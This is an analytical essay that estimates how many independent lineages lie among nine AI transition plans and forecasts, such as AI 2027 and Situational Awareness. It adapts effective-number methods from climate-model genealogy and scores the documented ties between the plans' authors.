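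Kokotajlo has not consistently predicted events too early. According to Astral Codex Ten, his 2021 scenario put American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't occur. Alexander again did the grading here, and Kokotajlo assessed the scenario himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. An outside judge might grade it differently, but the two dates are easy to check.

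Two forecasts tell us very little about whether they share a source, especially when the mistake they have in common is easy to make. If each has a 50% chance of being too early, both will be too early 25% of the time if they are independent, and 50% of the time if one was copied from the other. Finding that both were too early therefore only doubles the odds of copying. If the mistake is unusual, and each team had only a 5% chance of making it, it will appear in both forecasts 0.25% of the time if they are independent and 5% of the time if one was copied, so finding it in both multiplies the odds of copying by twenty.

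A shared error about when superintelligence will arrive would be weak evidence of a common source, because the mistake is easy to make and could have a cause that neither team could foresee. MIRI's researcher warned that *AI 2027* was unrealistically smooth, because wars, tariffs or new laws would slow progress more than lucky breakthroughs could speed it up. A war over Taiwan could delay AI by years and make both forecasts look wrong, even if the two teams had never spoken. The assumption that a single company will dominate would be a better test, since people who followed the industry closely had already rejected it. If that assumption proves wrong and also appears in other plans by former OpenAI staff, but rarely in plans by outsiders, the case for a common source will be much stronger.

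## Estimating the number of independent lineages

Climate scientists have also had to ask how many of their models are independent. More than two dozen models contributed to the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and most of the report's projections were simple averages of their results. Averaging cancels the models' separate errors but not an error that many of them share, and their agreement then makes a projection look more certain than it is.

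The effective number measures how many independent lineages the transition plans represent. It is the number of fully independent plans that would be as diverse as the linked plans. It needn't be a whole number, and it doesn't show which plans belong together.

### How climate models came to be related

Edwards writes in *A Brief History of Atmospheric GCMs* (general circulation models) that three American groups had continuing programmes to simulate the circulation of the atmosphere by 1965. New groups commonly started with a copy of another group's model, and some of their founders had been students or post-docs of the original three. David Randall, who had studied under the modeller Akio Arakawa, took one model with him to Colorado State University in 1988. A visiting Australian scientist brought his team's model to the National Center for Atmospheric Research, where it became the first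 version of the Community Climate Model. The second version began with code from a European forecasting centre and added parts from three other models. Several more groups then adopted this second version.

Chuck Leith comes closest to being an independent author in this history. He knew of two rival efforts but worked mostly alone, wrote his code from the manual for a computer that hadn't been delivered yet, and had a working model by 1961.

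Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, point out that when developers fork a model, copying its code and developing it under a new name, users may think it is a new model. They traced the ancestry of 167 models from publications and documentation, since few groups release their code. Of these, 114 had taken part in CMIP, the international project that compares climate models. Kuma (2023), in a presentation with the same title, sorted the models into 12 main families and reported that models in the same family often have similar climate properties.

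One group can copy from another without any contact between them. PCIC's *Climate Model Genealogy* (2024), a brief from a Canadian climate consortium, explains that a group can rebuild a model component from another group's published results. Writers of transition plans can likewise take a premise from a public report.

### Recognising relatives by their output

The models' ancestry also shows in their output. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time, and recovered many known relationships. Models from the same institution were similar, as were models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. Knutti and others examined the next generation in a second paper called *Climate model genealogy* (2013). The new models agreed better with observations,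 but most were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some shared code and ideas with other models. They argue that this interdependence complicates the interpretation of the models' combined results and "largely goes unnoticed".

The two kinds of evidence can disagree. In their review *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) found no universally accepted way to decide whether models are independent. Models can reach similar results by different mechanisms, so their output can make them look related when they aren't. Kuma and colleagues cite an experiment with water-flow models in which researchers knew the true ancestry but couldn't fully reconstruct it from the output. Still, one study in the 2019 review found that sharing even a single identical component, such as the ocean or land model, made two models' results measurably closer.

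### Twenty-four climate models

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) estimated how many independent models a group of 24 was equivalent to. They compared the models' simulations of the years 1979 to 1999 with observations for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and sea surface temperature. For each quantity, they mapped where each model was wrong and by how much, then measured how closely the pattern of errors matched between models, regardless of the errors' size.

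All the models had some errors in common. In winter rainfall, for example, the model closest to the average error map had a correlation of 0.81 with it, and even the most unusual model had one of 0.52. Pennell and Reichler subtracted this common part from each model's errors to see how much resemblance was left. The 24 models then counted as about 9 independent models by one method and 7.5 by another. With the common errors left in, the second method gave only three or four.

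A reader who worries that everyone could be wrong together should prefer the lower figure, because averaging does not remove shared errors. With those errors removed, the effective number still ranged from about 3 to about 15, depending on the quantity. Nine transition plans could likewise contain many separate opinions about China and very few about the speed of AI research.

Known relationships between climate models explained little of the similarity in their errors. Nine pairs of models had clearly correlated errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But when Pennell and Reichler removed six models to break up these pairs, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. The rest of the similarity probably came from similar design choices across the field. If the same is true of transition plans, a list of shared employers and reviewers will leave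 out most of what their writers have in common.

Plans can't be compared as climate models can. Each of the 24 models had produced values for 35 quantities in four seasons across the globe, which could be checked against observations. A plan contains perhaps a dozen forecasts, the questions and terms differ from plan to plan, and most of the forecasts can't be checked yet. Nobody can calculate how strongly the errors of *Situational Awareness* correlate with those of the MIRI treaty. An estimate for the plans therefore has to start from the ties between their writers and assume how much correlation each tie represents.

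One crude remedy in climate science is to keep only one model from each institution. Kuma and colleagues report the objection that this can discard substantially different models and overestimate independence where institutions share code. Applied to the nine plans, this rule would remove only one of the AI Futures Project's two scenarios. The remaining eight plans would count as separate opinions, although people at MIRI and the AI Futures Project read each other's drafts.

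### Three ways to calculate an effective number

Suppose nine plans each give a date for superintelligence and a reader averages them. If their errors are independent and equally large on average, the variance of the average (its expected squared error, if the errors have no common bias) is one ninth of a single plan's. If the errors have an average correlation of r, the variance falls only to (1 + 8r)/9 of a single plan's. The effective number is the number of independent plans that would do equally well. For n plans it is

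n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine plans and r = 0.4, this averaging formula gives 9/4.2, or about 2.1. With r = 0.2, it gives 9/2.6, or about 3.5. Adding more plans of the same kind barely raises the result, which can never exceed 1/r. A thousand plans with an average correlation of 0.4 would be equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

Pennell and Reichler got their figure of 7.5 from a different formula, which uses the eigenvalues of the correlation table. The table has a row and a column for each plan, and each entry is the correlation between two plans' errors. An eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation lies along one independent direction. With nine plans there are nine eigenvalues, and they always add up to nine. The effective number is

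(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

If the plans are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the formula gives 81/9, or 9. If they are identical, one eigenvalue is 9, the others are 0, and the formula gives 81/81, or 1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.4, one eigenvalue is 4.2 and the other eight are 0.6. Their squares add up to 20.52, so the effective number is 81/20.52, or about 3.9.

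Ecologists use Hill numbers, which need groups instead of correlations. They were designed to measure how many species a habitat has when some species are common and others rare. If each group contains a share p of the plans, the Hill number of order q is

(Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

where the sum runs over the groups. At order 1 the formula breaks down, and ecologists use the value it approaches, the exponential of −Σ p ln p. Take an invented division of the nine plans into groups of 5, 3 and 1. Order 0 simply counts the groups and gives 3. Order 1 gives 2.55, and order 2, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives 81/35, or 2.31. Higher orders give less weight to small groups, so the plan that stands alone counts for less and less.

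Kuma's count of 12 families is a Hill number of order 0, which ignores the size of each family. If one family contributed half of the models and the other eleven were small, the Hill numbers of higher orders would be well below 12. Community detection could group the plans, but the highest-scoring division changed when one person's old job dropped out of the data.

The averaging and eigenvalue formulas gave 2.1 and 3.9 for the same correlation of 0.4 because they measure different things. The averaging formula measures how much a reader gains by combining the plans, which is limited because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. The eigenvalue formula measures how many different ways the plans vary. It squares each correlation, so moderate correlations reduce its result much less. Squaring 0.4 gives 0.16, and putting 0.16 into the averaging formula also gives 3.9.

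Hill numbers treat two plans as either the same or unrelated. If every correlation really were 0 or 1, the averaging formula, the eigenvalue formula and the Hill number of order 2 would agree. For the groups of 5, 3 and 1, all three give 2.31.

The averaging formula suits the nine plans best, because the purpose is to judge how much their agreement on a premise is worth.

### Scoring the 36 pairs

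Nine plans form 36 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the two plans share an author. It scores 0.5 if authors of the two plans worked for the same employer at the same time, if an author of one reviewed or contributed to the other before publication, or if authors of both wrote a small joint paper. It scores 0 if the records show none of these. The scores stand in for correlations. If S is the sum of all 36, the average correlation is S/36 and the averaging formula becomes

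81 / (9 + 2S)

Each pair appears once in the table.

| | Plan A | MIRI treaty | *Situational Awareness* | DeepMind paper | Amodei's essay | *Superintelligence Strategy* | OpenAI document | Gladstone plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MIRI treaty | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Situational Awareness* | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
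| DeepMind paper | | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Amodei's essay | | | | | | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | | | | | | | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI document | | | | | | | | 0 |

Only the AI Futures Project's two scenarios score 1 with each other. Both score 0.5 with the MIRI treaty, because Kokotajlo and Larsen commented on a draft of it, and with *Situational Awareness*, because Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner were at OpenAI together. *AI 2027* scores 0.5 with the DeepMind paper because Neel Nanda reviewed the scenario and co-wrote the paper. The three remaining scores come from the weak overlaps at Google. No pair scores for a small joint paper, because the joint papers by writers of rival plans each had at least 14 authors.

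The scores add up to 5, so the effective number of independent plans among the nine would be 81/19, or about 4.3.

The rule sometimes gives odd results. Hendrycks's conversation with Plan A's authors about his deterrence paper scores 0 because it wasn't a review, while the weaker tie between Schmidt and Amodei scores 0.5. Without the three Google ties, the estimate rises to 5.1.

A stricter scoring drops every tie based only on employment and keeps the shared authors, the MIRI reviews and Nanda's review of *AI 2027*. A looser scoring keeps every tie in the table and gives another nine pairs 0.5. Three of these pairs link Amodei's essay to *Situational Awareness* and both AI Futures Project scenarios through his time at OpenAI, even though he left before the other authors arrived. Four link those four plans to OpenAI's document, on the assumption that its unnamed authors had worked with the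 plans' authors or inherited their ideas. The last two are for Hendrycks's conversation and for the 14-author workshop report that links Plan A to the DeepMind paper.

| Scoring | Pairs above 0 | Sum of scores | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter: no ties from employment alone | 4 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Main | 9 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Looser: also old jobs, unnamed authors, large papers and conversations | 18 | 9.5 | 2.9 |

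The documented ties suggest about three to six independent lineages, and four is a reasonable single estimate. The Gladstone plan has no ties under any of the scorings, so it always counts as a separate lineage.

### How the estimate could be wrong

The scores are assumptions. No evidence shows that reviewing a draft makes two plans' errors correlate at 0.5 rather than 0.25 or 0.75. Using 0.25 would change the main estimate to 5.4, and using 0.75 would change it to 3.5. The scores also can't all be true correlations. *AI 2027* and Plan A score 1 with each other, so their errors would have to have the same correlation with those of any third plan, but *AI 2027* scores 0.5 with the DeepMind paper and Plan A scores 0. Raising Plan A's score with the DeepMind paper to 0.5 removes the contradiction and lowers the estimate to just under 4.1. Changing the formula has a larger effect than this correction,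 because the eigenvalue formula gives 5.4 with the original scores.

Gaps in the records make the plans look more independent than they are, because a pair with no known tie scores 0. The OpenAI document has no ties in the main scoring only because its authors are unnamed. The Gladstone plan has none partly because its interviewees are unnamed. The other seven plans alone count as only 2.9 independent lineages, so the two that are hardest to trace contribute about a third of the total. If five of the 27 pairs scored 0 in the table actually have a tie worth 0.5, the estimate for all nine plans falls to 3.4.

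The method can be roughly tested on climate models, because Pennell and Reichler measured how their errors correlate. Scoring the nine related pairs among 24 models as 1 and all other pairs as 0 gives an estimate of 24²/(24 + 18), or about 13.7 independent models. The estimates based on measured correlations were 7.5 to 9 without the errors common to all models, and three or four with them. Counting only known relationships would therefore have overestimated the number of independent models by at least half.

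The estimate for the plans probably errs in the same direction. Their authors have read many of the same books and watched the same AI systems improve, whether or not they ever met. If this background gave every pair now scored 0 a correlation of 0.2, the effective number would be 2.7. The true figure is therefore more likely near the bottom of the range than the top. There is no way to calculate how near, because the plans have no equivalent of the common error map.

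Some ties may be harmless, and leaving them out would raise the estimate. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that climate models ought to agree wherever observations are good, and that independence matters only where the evidence leaves room for doubt. Several plans rely on the fact that the supply of advanced chips is concentrated. Anyone can check this, so it hardly matters whether the writers learned it from each other. They have much less evidence about how much automated research would speed up AI, so a shared source on that question could mislead all of them.

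Copying can also spread good work. Kuma and colleagues note that a group may build on an existing model because it is good, and that penalising it for the resemblance could keep the field from settling on the right answer. Similarly, a critical reviewer who corrects a mistake in two drafts improves both plans, but the formula still counts the reviewer as a loss of independence. The pair scores don't show whether a reviewer corrected a mistake or passed one on.

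The choice of plans affects the estimate as much as the scoring does. Dropping Plan A leaves fewer plans but raises the estimate from 4.3 to 4.6. This happens because the formula takes an average in which every plan has the same weight, so including both scenarios from the AI Futures Project counts that group twice among the nine. Adding three plans whose writers have no ties to the nine or to each other would raise the estimate to 6.5, and three Chinese plans might well do that. The estimate therefore applies only to these nine plans.

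### Data that would improve it

The names of the people who wrote OpenAI's document would help more than almost any other single record. If they had worked with Amodei, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, four pairs would go from 0 to 0.5 and the estimate would fall to 3.5. Gladstone's list of interviewees could help as much. Searching for joint papers by DeepMind's thirty or so signatories would be tedious but would not require anyone's permission.

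More records of this kind would improve the list of ties, but measuring shared errors requires forecasts. Someone could ask an author of each plan for probabilities on the same 30 questions, covering subjects such as chip production, AI revenue, coding ability, treaty negotiations and accidents, and then wait two or three years for the questions to resolve. The correlations between their errors could go straight into the correlation table, so nobody would have to decide how much correlation a shared employer implies. With 30 independent questions, the correlation for a single pair would have a standard error of nearly 0.2, which is too large to support much of a conclusion about any two plans. The formula uses the average over all 36 pairs, which should be more precise.

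The questions would have to be about different things. Ten questions about computing power would count as little more than one, since an author who overestimates the number of chips will probably get all ten wrong in the same direction. Pennell and Reichler had the same problem with neighbouring points on the map, because a climate model that is too warm at one point is usually too warm at the next. In the method that compares such points, they used only those far enough apart for the errors to be less alike.

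Authors could also record their probabilities before they read anyone else's draft and again afterwards. This would show how much each exchange of drafts changed their probabilities, and whether it made them more accurate.
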